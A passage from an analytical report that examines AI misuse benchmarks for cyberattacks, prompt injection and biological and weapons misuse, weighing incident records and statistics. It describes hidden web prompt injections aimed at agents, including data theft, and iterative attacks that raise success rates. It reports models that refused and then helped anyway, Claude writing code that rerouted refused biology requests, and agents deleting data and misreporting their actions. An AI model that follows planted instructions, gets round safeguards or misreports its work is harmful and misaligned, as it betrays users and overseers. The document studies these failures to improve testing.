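| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8.3% | 4 |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installing malware | 3.2% | 2 |

Exploiting a flaw, the stage that existing tests cover best, accounted for less than a tenth of the cost on average. But some exploit development may be counted under preparing tools, so the table doesn't show that exploitation skills are unimportant. The experts also studied exceptionally damaging attacks, many of them by governments, whereas an ordinary criminal with a stolen password might spend very little on preparing tools.

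For the benchmark, the team selected 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the private library of the company Pattern Labs. Because the tasks were private, a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per task and solved 11 of the 50. It solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and 30% on developing malware, but only 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. A test of exploitation alone would have missed most of what the model could do.

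If each task belongs to only one of those groups, the percentages imply 16 tasks on exploitation, 15 on avoiding detection, ten on malware and nine on reconnaissance. That is a much broader mix than most earlier tests had, but it had no separate group for the final stage, which includes sorting stolen data and which the experts estimated at 17.6% of the cost.

The tasks are also less closely tied to the recorded attempts than the figure of 12,000 suggests. Real cases guided the choice of tasks, but the tasks were existing puzzles rather than reconstructions of attacks. Much of the evidence on AI use came from state-linked groups that Google already tracked, so attacks by ordinary criminals probably had little influence on the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues weighted techniques by how common they were, but the headline result of 11 out of 50 counts every task equally.

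The single tasks from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) still cover exploitation, avoiding detection and simulated network attacks, the same three types Google DeepMind used. CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber add longer attacks and real products, and AISI's ranges have developed in a similar direction. These newer tests are much harder, but their main scores still don't reflect how often attackers use each step.

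The recorded attempts are also out of date. Many of Google's 2025 examples were requests for research or help with code. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting a shift from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work without supervision. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to keep updating their set of attacks, and a version based on today's records would need to focus far more on how attackers coordinate agents.

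### Familiar attacks or unused abilities

Some of the best evidence for testing familiar attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026 it reported a marked rise in attacks by AI agents, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. The attacks were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The NCSC was advising organisations rather than test designers, but its findings suggest that a benchmark full of exotic exploits would represent current attacks poorly.

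But a record of past attacks can't include what no attacker has yet been able to do. The script for bypassing two-factor authentication was the first zero-day exploit Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that it attributed to AI. A test based only on earlier cases would have left that ability out. Anthropic has since described a Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

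The NCSC itself considers more than current attacks. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that the latest models had changed the risks they face. A week earlier it had seen mostly familiar attacks, but a model that can break into a hardened network gives attackers options they haven't used yet.

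Both kinds of test are worth running, but for different decisions. Tests of abilities that attackers haven't been recorded using suit release decisions, where the worst case matters most. Tests that guide monitoring should give more weight to phishing, stolen credentials and other methods already seen in recorded attacks. A combined score would serve neither decision well, because a model could get much better at finding unknown flaws without getting any better at exploiting a stolen password.

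Tests of familiar attacks also need to measure more than whether the model succeeds. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than attackers' goals. A pass doesn't show how long the model took or how many companies it could attack at once. In the ShinyHunters-linked thefts, getting from one stolen key to control of a company's cloud systems took about three hours. A tester could start a model from the same position, compare its time with that figure, and record what it costs and how often it sets off an alarm.

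## Checking prompt-injection tests for AI agents

Researchers who study AI cyberattacks depend largely on what victims and AI companies disclose, but outsiders can look for indirect prompt injections directly, because many of the planted instructions are on public web pages. The best-known benchmarks for these attacks, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, date from 2024, when hardly anyone had looked for real examples.

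### How the benchmarks build their attacks

InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might need with 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool's reply contains the attacker's instruction, and the agent fails if it acts on that instruction. Some instructions would harm the user directly, and others would steal private data. *The Agent Incident Registry* sorts AI agents and their components into 12 types, such as coding agents, plugins and memory stores. InjecAgent's tools correspond to only three of these types: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

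AgentDojo simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. In each setting, it pairs the user's tasks with tasks planted by an attacker, and its standard attack surrounds the planted task with text that presents it as important. A program then inspects the simulated accounts and files to see which tasks the agent carried out. Agent Security Bench has ten scenarios with more than 400 tools and also includes attacks on the agent's memory.

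*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work these benchmarks give an agent and built a harder one for comparison. The figures are averages per user task.

| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps needed | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Short tasks can make a defence look better than it is. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the agent can plan to open the file and make the payment before it reads anything. A defence can then block whatever isn't in the plan, including the attack. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. The benchmark also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence loses little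 by ignoring every instruction it finds.

One defence, CaMeL, fixes the agent's plan in advance. On AgentDojo, it stopped almost every attack while the agent completed many of its tasks. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. AgentDyn is an extreme test of such defences because all 60 of its tasks require replanning. Real work probably falls between the two benchmarks.

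### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude innocent uses, such as tutorials about the attack. Only 43% of the matches were real injections.

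These 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The team found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They used the additional injections to study what injections look like but not how common they are, because they had searched only for pages containing the phrases.

Site operators had planted 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job adverts, and 2% were in comments and similar posts by users. Li and colleagues criticize AgentDojo for putting an attack in the main text of a website, which they think is unrealistic because only the owner can write there. In AgentDyn, they put it in an advertising banner instead. Their objection is fair for sites with honest owners, but on the open web the owner is usually the one who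 planted the injection.

Few of these instructions are meant for human readers. About 87% of the 15,387 injections were invisible to someone viewing the page. About 70% of all injections were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with a page. Others were in the page itself but hidden, most often because the text was the same colour as the background or another element covered it. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection at that time.

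Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections, each worded differently, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Format of the page | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% |
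| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% |

Small models given plain text did worst, at 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. But the low rates for HTML and full responses don't prove that models resisted the attacks. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs ended in errors because the input was too long for some models.

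The 1.6% is an average over distinct wordings, so a wording found once counts as much as one found thousands of times. Because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, the average doesn't describe the typical injection an agent would meet. The experiment also didn't test whether an agent would go on to do anything harmful.

### What the planted instructions were for

The team sorted the injections by aim. An injection could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

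| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Tested by InjecAgent or AgentDojo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 (58%) | 1,864 | Rarely |
| Stop AI from reusing personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 (27%) | 1,795 | No |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 (20%) | 245 | No |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 (17%) | 121 | No |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 (10%) | 139 | Rarely |
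| Steal data | 13 (0.1%) | 10 | Yes, a main aim |

The mismatch is largest for data theft. If AgentDojo's 629 cases matched the mix of attacks on the web, they would probably include at most one data-theft case. The study has no category for payments made in the user's name, a standard goal in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The closest match is 157 injections, counted under disruption, that try to make a system run destructive commands.

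The most common template was an instruction for the model to abandon its task and produce random numbers. This would spoil the output of a program that copies websites in bulk, but it would do little harm to someone who wanted one page summarised. The second most common template appeared 1,463 times, all on two hosts, so counting hosts instead of injections would reduce its count to two.

Many of the instructions, such as a request that AI systems not copy someone's profile, wouldn't count as attacks under the usual definition because they aren't meant to turn an agent against its user. InjecAgent and AgentDojo can reasonably leave these requests out of their attack cases. They would still be useful as test items, since an agent that treats every such request as an attack will ignore reasonable ones.

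The shares also depend on the search phrases, which came from earlier research and reports, so the study mostly found attacks that use familiar wording. It found that 99% of the injections directly tell the model to replace its task, partly because it searched for phrases that do so. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss disguised wording, instructions inside images, and most instructions in languages other than English. A site can also show an instruction only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, and an ordinary web archive would not contain that instruction.

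### Injections that a browser agent met in use

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several members of the team work at Perplexity, an AI search company. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the pages, and the team added others that contained suspicious phrases. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the team kept pages that received at least four of the six votes.

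After further checks, 32,187 cases with injections from production websites remained, and the team added 6,488 constructed cases from an earlier benchmark. They kept each injection's wording but rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. Every attacked page is paired with an otherwise identical page without the injection. This prevents a detector from scoring well by recognising the topic or layout of attacked pages, the way detectors had recognised the quirks of the simulated air force base.

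Chen and colleagues label each case as production or constructed, but their main detection results combine the two, so they don't show which kind is harder to detect. The combined results still limit how much the two detection rates can differ. GPT-6 Astra's scores on HTML pages imply that it caught about 96.5% of the attacks. If production cases make up 83% of the test set, as they do of the whole benchmark, it caught at least 95.8% of them, even if every attack it missed was a production case. If every missed attack was instead a constructed case, it caught only about 79% of the constructed ones. Production injections might therefore be much easier for this model to detect than constructed ones, but they can't be much harder.

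The benchmark's production cases are real attacks, but the selection process makes them easier to detect by limiting them to kinds that models recognise. An injection could enter the benchmark only if a classifier or a list of phrases flagged it and most of the voting models agreed. One of those models, GPT-5.5, was later among the detectors tested.

A model can also detect an injection and still follow it. Fifteen models did the user's task on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, judged whether those pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it recognised the same injection in the other test. GPT-6 Astra also flagged 14 to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Half of the benchmark's pages contain an attack, compared with eight in a million in the web study. At the web study's rate, nearly all of this model's alarms would be false.

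Data theft is the aim of 6,887 of the 38,675 injections in BrowseSafe++, a much larger share than on the open web. Even if all the constructed cases were attempts at theft, at least 399 of the production injections (1.2%) would be too, which is about 15 times the share in the web study. Some of the gap may come from how the two teams chose and labelled their cases. But the agent also read email and shared documents, which supplied 19% of the production cases and are mostly missing from public web archives. An assessor who relied on Common Crawl alone would probably give theft too little weight.

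### Incidents with and without an attacker

*The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported responsibly to a developer or vendor | 199 | 2 |
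| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half the records are therefore flaws and demonstrations that almost never hurt anyone. The 92 safety failures include agents that deleted files or published material without being told to. InjecAgent doesn't cover such failures, because every one of its cases has an attacker. That is reasonable for a prompt-injection test, but a good score doesn't show that an agent is safe to use.

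The counts can't be read as rates because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. They also depend heavily on a few sources. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved actual harm. Excluding one research website, which supplied 75 of those records, raises the share to 31%.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt incidents using a system called ROGUE-AI. From 253 reports, they found 199 suitable incidents in which an action chosen by an agent caused harm or served an attacker. Of the 72 that did harm in the real world, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. Another 89 were attacks researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of those were prompt injection.

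Prompt injection is therefore far more prominent in demonstrations than in recorded harm. Its effects may also be harder to notice, because a copied email is less obvious than a deleted database. The share of incidents without an attacker depends on which incidents a catalogue includes. In the registry, harmful attacks slightly outnumber harmful safety failures, even among records where a generative agent took the action.

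### What rebuilding an incident adds

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. Reports blamed the use of one database for both development and the live site. Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of this situation in which running the project's tests would wipe the live records. They also built a control that differed only in that the tests used a temporary database.

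Five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This difference is evidence for the reported cause, and a news story alone can't provide such evidence. When the team rebuilt a prompt injection, the control had harmless text of the same length in place of the planted text. A program checked the final state of the files, accounts and messages for harm, because agents often misreport what they have done.

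The team made 108 such reconstructions of 96 incidents. The five models repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. All five caused more harm in the reconstructions without an attacker than in the reconstructions of prompt injection.

Rebuilding a published attack can also show that it works less well on newer models. In the main runs, 12 published exploits against commercial products succeeded in only two of 180 sessions, although the planted text usually reached the model. The team later reran eight of them with more of the original products' details restored. Five of the eight worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, but no more than four worked on any of the five current models. A benchmark made from old exploits could therefore give a current model a good score while revealing little about how it handles new exploits.

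Some details can't be recovered because reports rarely give the model's version, its standing instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. Four of the published exploits worked only because the product displayed an image in the agent's reply, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker. A reconstruction that left out the image display would make the product look safe. After several rounds of changes and tests on older models, 12 of the 108 reconstructions still hadn't produced the reported harm. Those reports could still be accurate, since the missing context may have caused the agent's harmful behavior.

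The results also depend on the builder's choices. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only six. A reconstruction also can't show how common an incident is. The 18 to 33% figure is the chance of harm once an agent is in the dangerous situation, and nobody has measured how often agents get into one.

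### More attacks in the test than in use

A test set needs enough attacks to measure detection, so it usually contains a far larger share of them than an agent would encounter in actual use. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents. The paper's test set, ADR-Bench, has 302 tasks, of which 42 (13.9%) are malicious. The version of AgentDojo it uses for comparison has 93 tasks, of which 38 (41%) are malicious.

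The ADR-Bench paper describes the 13.9% as a realistic imbalance, but also says the benchmark isn't meant to match how often each kind of incident occurs in use. At Uber, leaked passwords and other secrets are fairly common, while most other types of attack are "exceedingly rare".

On ADR-Bench, the detector raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. In real use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were correct detections of activity that was harmless, mostly the company's own security tests. Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions that the detector had flagged as a precaution, so the benchmark and real-use results aren't strictly comparable.

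A benchmark result of no false alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, Uber's detector, which processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, would raise more than 100 false alarms daily.

### Crude attacks and targeted ones

The injections found on the open web are mostly crude, and they rarely work. In BrowseSafe++, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5 to 4% of tasks, depending on the model, which is consistent with the 1.6% in the web study. Neither figure applies to an attacker who has chosen a specific victim.

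An agent reading random pages from Common Crawl would follow a known type of injection roughly once every eight million pages, since about eight pages in a million contain one and about 1.6% of those might work. This estimate is very rough because agents don't read pages at random. A criminal who wants one company's files can avoid those odds by sending the company an email that its agent will read. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated such an attack, EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A prepared email could make the assistant send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it.

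Targeted attackers can also practise. Chen and colleagues let a program revise each injection up to 64 times in response to what the agent did, which raised success rates to between 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% for Kimi K2. Someone emailing a stranger's agent could not see its responses, but an attacker who knows which product the victim uses could often buy the same product and practise on that. The revised attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to change something, such as a file, than when the goal was only to change its answer (8% versus 41% for Claude Sonnet 5).

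Crude attacks therefore understate what a determined attacker can achieve, though there is little evidence so far that many attackers have tried. The registry lists EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, and no model that Wang and colleagues tested repeated it. Thefts that went unnoticed may be missing from both collections.

A developer could use injections copied from the web to estimate how well an agent resists attacks during ordinary browsing. To estimate how well it resists a targeted attack, the developer would need testers who know the product and can place text in the emails and shared documents the agent reads.

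## Checking tests for rare biological and weapons misuse

Researchers can find prompt injections by searching the web, but very little is public about people who seek AI help with biological weapons. When Anthropic described five biology cases in September 2026, it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind. With almost no record of attacks to work from, test designers relied on experts' views of what a would-be attacker would find difficult. That depends on who the attacker is, since a question that a beginner can't understand may be routine for a working virologist.

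### Questions written by experts

An early and widely used test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 set of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It leaves out the most dangerous facts and tests related knowledge instead. A model can do well by recognising the right answer, which is a very different skill from helping someone rescue a failed experiment.

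The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work. Its troubleshooting questions, many of which include an image, cover methods that both vaccine researchers and weapon-makers might use. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material from this test too. A model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing on a question with five statements would succeed only about 3% of the time. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

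Scores on this test aren't always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It lists 107 such questions out of 279 in total, whereas SecureBio puts the total at 322.

SecureBio measures models' willingness to help with BioTIER, a separate set of 542 prompts that includes both requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best performers combine the model's own refusals with separate safeguards and refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. But a user can still get help after a refusal. On some biological design tasks, GPT-5.5 said it was refusing and then solved part of the task.

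Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that expert-written questions contain technical terms a specialist would use, yet people often treat the scores as a prediction of how much a model would help a novice. A novice may not know how to describe what went wrong, and may not notice when the model's answer is mistaken.

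### Trials with novices

Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that AI made no difference. Partial progress was more informative, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group got through. Pooling results across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical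 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, so more practised users might have got more help.

The effect was much larger in a trial with no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took. However, only ten people answered the written questions, while another 47 did the programming tasks. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't making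 full use of them.

| Test | What it measures | User it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Recognising correct answers | Nobody in particular |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virus research | Someone who can describe the problem in technical terms |
| Zhang and colleagues' trial | Answering questions and completing computer tasks | A novice with time and several models |
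| Hong and colleagues' trial | Carrying out laboratory procedures | A novice with an equipped laboratory |

None of these tests measures how much AI helps a trained biologist in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the laboratory trial, says that trials with experts will be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

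METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Finding people who can run such a trial is a bigger problem than cost. Recruiting participants also takes effort. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-specialists.

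Developers' own risk thresholds also depend on the user. OpenAI defines its "High" level for biology as meaningfully helping a novice cause severe harm, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High. Anthropic uses two levels. CB-1 means a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 means it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

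Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had already called the CB-2 judgement for the earlier Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. The important uncertainty is now about experts, but most public trials study novices. The automated tests aimed at CB-2 are also not being renewed quickly. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 evidence, found that the newest such test it knew of dated from May 2026.

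### Scientists with laboratories of their own

The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists with plausible research aims, such as understanding a disease or developing painkillers. Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld their names, their institutions and the countries involved.

| Work the scientist wanted help with | Route to Claude | Effect of the biology safeguards |
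|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | A platform that served dozens of life scientists and evaded Anthropic's regional blocks | Blocked the requests |
| Planning, analysing and writing up research on avian influenza | A rented US server and an anonymous email address | Limited the scientist to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Allowed the work, which aimed to weaken the virus |
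| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to design new ones | An account that evaded the regional blocks | Mostly allowed the work |
| Redesigning toxins, and progress reports on the results | Accounts that broke the rules on supported regions | Mostly allowed the work |

In the first case, the platform's developer responded to Claude's refusals by building software to reroute requests automatically. If Claude was likely to refuse a biology request, the software sent it to another company's more permissive model. A test of the software failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

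A test like BioTIER would score each of Claude's refusals in this case as a success, which would be accurate as a measure of Claude. But it would not show whether the scientist got an answer. Finding that out would require sending the same request to several companies' models or testing the platform itself.

The scientists also wanted help that the tests don't measure. They asked for study plans, data analysis, grant applications and reports. At least some of them seem to have had the laboratories and hands-on skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help with the influenza research was mainly clerical. In the poxvirus case, a more capable model, Opus 5, drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. A tester could measure this kind of help by giving experienced biologists a harmless research problem and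 comparing how long they take and how good their plans are with and without AI.

The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a scientist's intent from technical requests alone, and that the company should offer its most powerful biology capabilities only to vetted users.

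### Whether to count a case without proof of intent

An attack record should contain real attacks, and nobody has shown that these scientists were attacking anyone. But excluding all such cases could also distort the record. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated users, while more capable users keep their work looking legitimate. If so, a record that required proof of intent would contain mainly attacks by unsophisticated users.

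Scientists may not know what their work is for, either. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If these researchers had been using an AI model, asking one of them what they intended would not have revealed the programme's aim.

But this argument could justify suspecting almost anyone. If looking innocent can be a sign of concealment, a scientist has no way to show that a project is harmless. Using a reseller isn't strong evidence of bad intent, because people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve need a reseller or some other workaround whatever their purpose. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Outsiders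 can't check how Anthropic told them apart because it withheld the details.

These cases are still worth recording if the assessor separates what is known from what is suspected. The evasion of access controls is well documented, so the assessor can record it as an attack on those controls. A separate field should list the purpose of the research as "unknown". The assessor can then report a benchmark's coverage with and without the cases of unknown purpose.

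A benchmark based on these cases would also need closely matched requests from legitimate biologists, because a model that refused to discuss viruses at all would greatly harm vaccine research.

### Weapons cases and the tests published with them

The purpose is clearer in most of Anthropic's six conventional-weapons cases. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the groups used Claude to develop software or specifications for weapons and their targeting. The other two used it to buy goods with military uses and to gather intelligence on a foreign weapon.

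The group in Yemen got as far as test-firing a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. In one of the Russian cases, a freelance team was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. Someone who sampled accounts at random would probably have missed the project.

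The buyer in the other Russian case made everyday business requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists. As with decomposition, few of these messages would warrant refusal in a test that evaluated each one separately.

Alongside these cases, Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which describes two groups of new capability tests. In the first, models try to link online accounts that belong to the same person, or use someone's photographs or posts to work out where they are. In the second, a model writes software for a simulated drone and gets a fixed number of test flights to improve the software.

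Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km on the photographs. The best human players of a similar geography game had a median error of 151 km, but the comparison is rough because the game used street-level images that players could look around in. On the main drone test, Claude Opus 5 hit the target in 20% of 540 simulated launches and Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.7%. No model consistently solved the hardest settings, so the drone test can still measure progress, which is becoming difficult with question-and-answer tests in biology.

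Anthropic uses the incidents to show that people are already using models for this work, and the tests to show how quickly the models are improving. So it doesn't need a test with a simulated drone as evidence that the threat is real. The incidents also guided the choice of task, since they included work on drones.

The tests only partly match the cases. A small simulated drone is much closer to the Russian team's project than to a rocket or a purchasing operation. A simulation also can't reproduce the hardware problems that may have ruined the test in Yemen. The same company found the cases and wrote the tests, so a kind of weapons work that its monitoring misses could easily be missing from its tests too.

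### How many items a clean result needs

With so few incidents to study, a developer might hope that a large enough test could show that a harm is rare. Suppose the publisher's chatbot gets through all fifty questions without revealing an ending. If it revealed endings at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

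$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the fifty questions, the upper bound is about 6%. For a test the size of AdvBench, with 520 prompts, it is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that upper bound, 10,000 similar requests would produce about 57 harmful answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million prompts. These bounds apply only to requests like those in the test, which may differ from real attacks.

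Kaur uses the same reasoning to ask how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two possibilities, a harm rate of *p* and a rate half as high. Their likelihood ratio after *n* clean trials is

$$\Lambda_0=\left[\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right]^n$$

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower rate. A ratio of 0.1 shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, so even odds become ten to one in its favour. Reaching that ratio takes roughly 4.6 divided by *p* items.

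| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts find no harm | Items needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to detect a harm rate of 1% but too few to reliably detect one of 0.01%. Someone who was 50% confident that the rate was below 0.01% would be only about 51% confident after a clean result.

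If a developer runs 458 tests and all come back clean, the odds shift tenfold toward a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. That is good evidence for the lower rate, but failing 0.5% of the time would still be far too often for requests for help with a pandemic virus.

Kaur treats 100,000 items as the most anyone could feasibly run. With that many, a clean result can't double the odds if the harm rate is below about one in 70,000. The true rates of biological misuse are disputed and largely unmeasured, so Kaur doesn't claim they are this low. But if they are, larger benchmarks won't solve the problem.

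A stricter judge can help, because a test needs fewer items when the event it counts is more common. The judge could count a response as harmful if it supplies even one useful step. The test would then support a claim only about useful steps, and the developer would have to show separately how those steps relate to serious harm.

### Counting near-duplicates

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but a model will tend to treat near-duplicates alike. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

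$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}$$

Here *m* is the average number of items in a family of similar requests, and *ρ* measures how closely the results within a family agree. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

If a benchmark has 520 prompts in families of ten and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. The upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If the results within each family were always the same, the benchmark would in effect have only 52 items, and the upper bound would be nearly 6%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the usual formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering directly.

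Asking the same question several times also makes results hard to interpret if a report counts only the prompts that failed. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports on five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a standard refusal, so the share of prompts that can go wrong is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. The card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses. That share is what matters to users, because each user receives a response.

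The launches in the drone test are also clustered. The 540 launches came from 45 runs of 12, and the model kept revising its own software within each run, so a good or bad idea at the start could affect all 12 launches.

Independent prompts would be especially hard to write in biology, because experts worry about a fairly small number of pathogens and methods. BioTIER has 542 prompts, chosen by experts, and a model should refuse only some of them. A set of 46,049 would be 85 times as large, and most of the extra prompts would probably be rewordings of the existing ones.

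### Evidence for harms too rare to count

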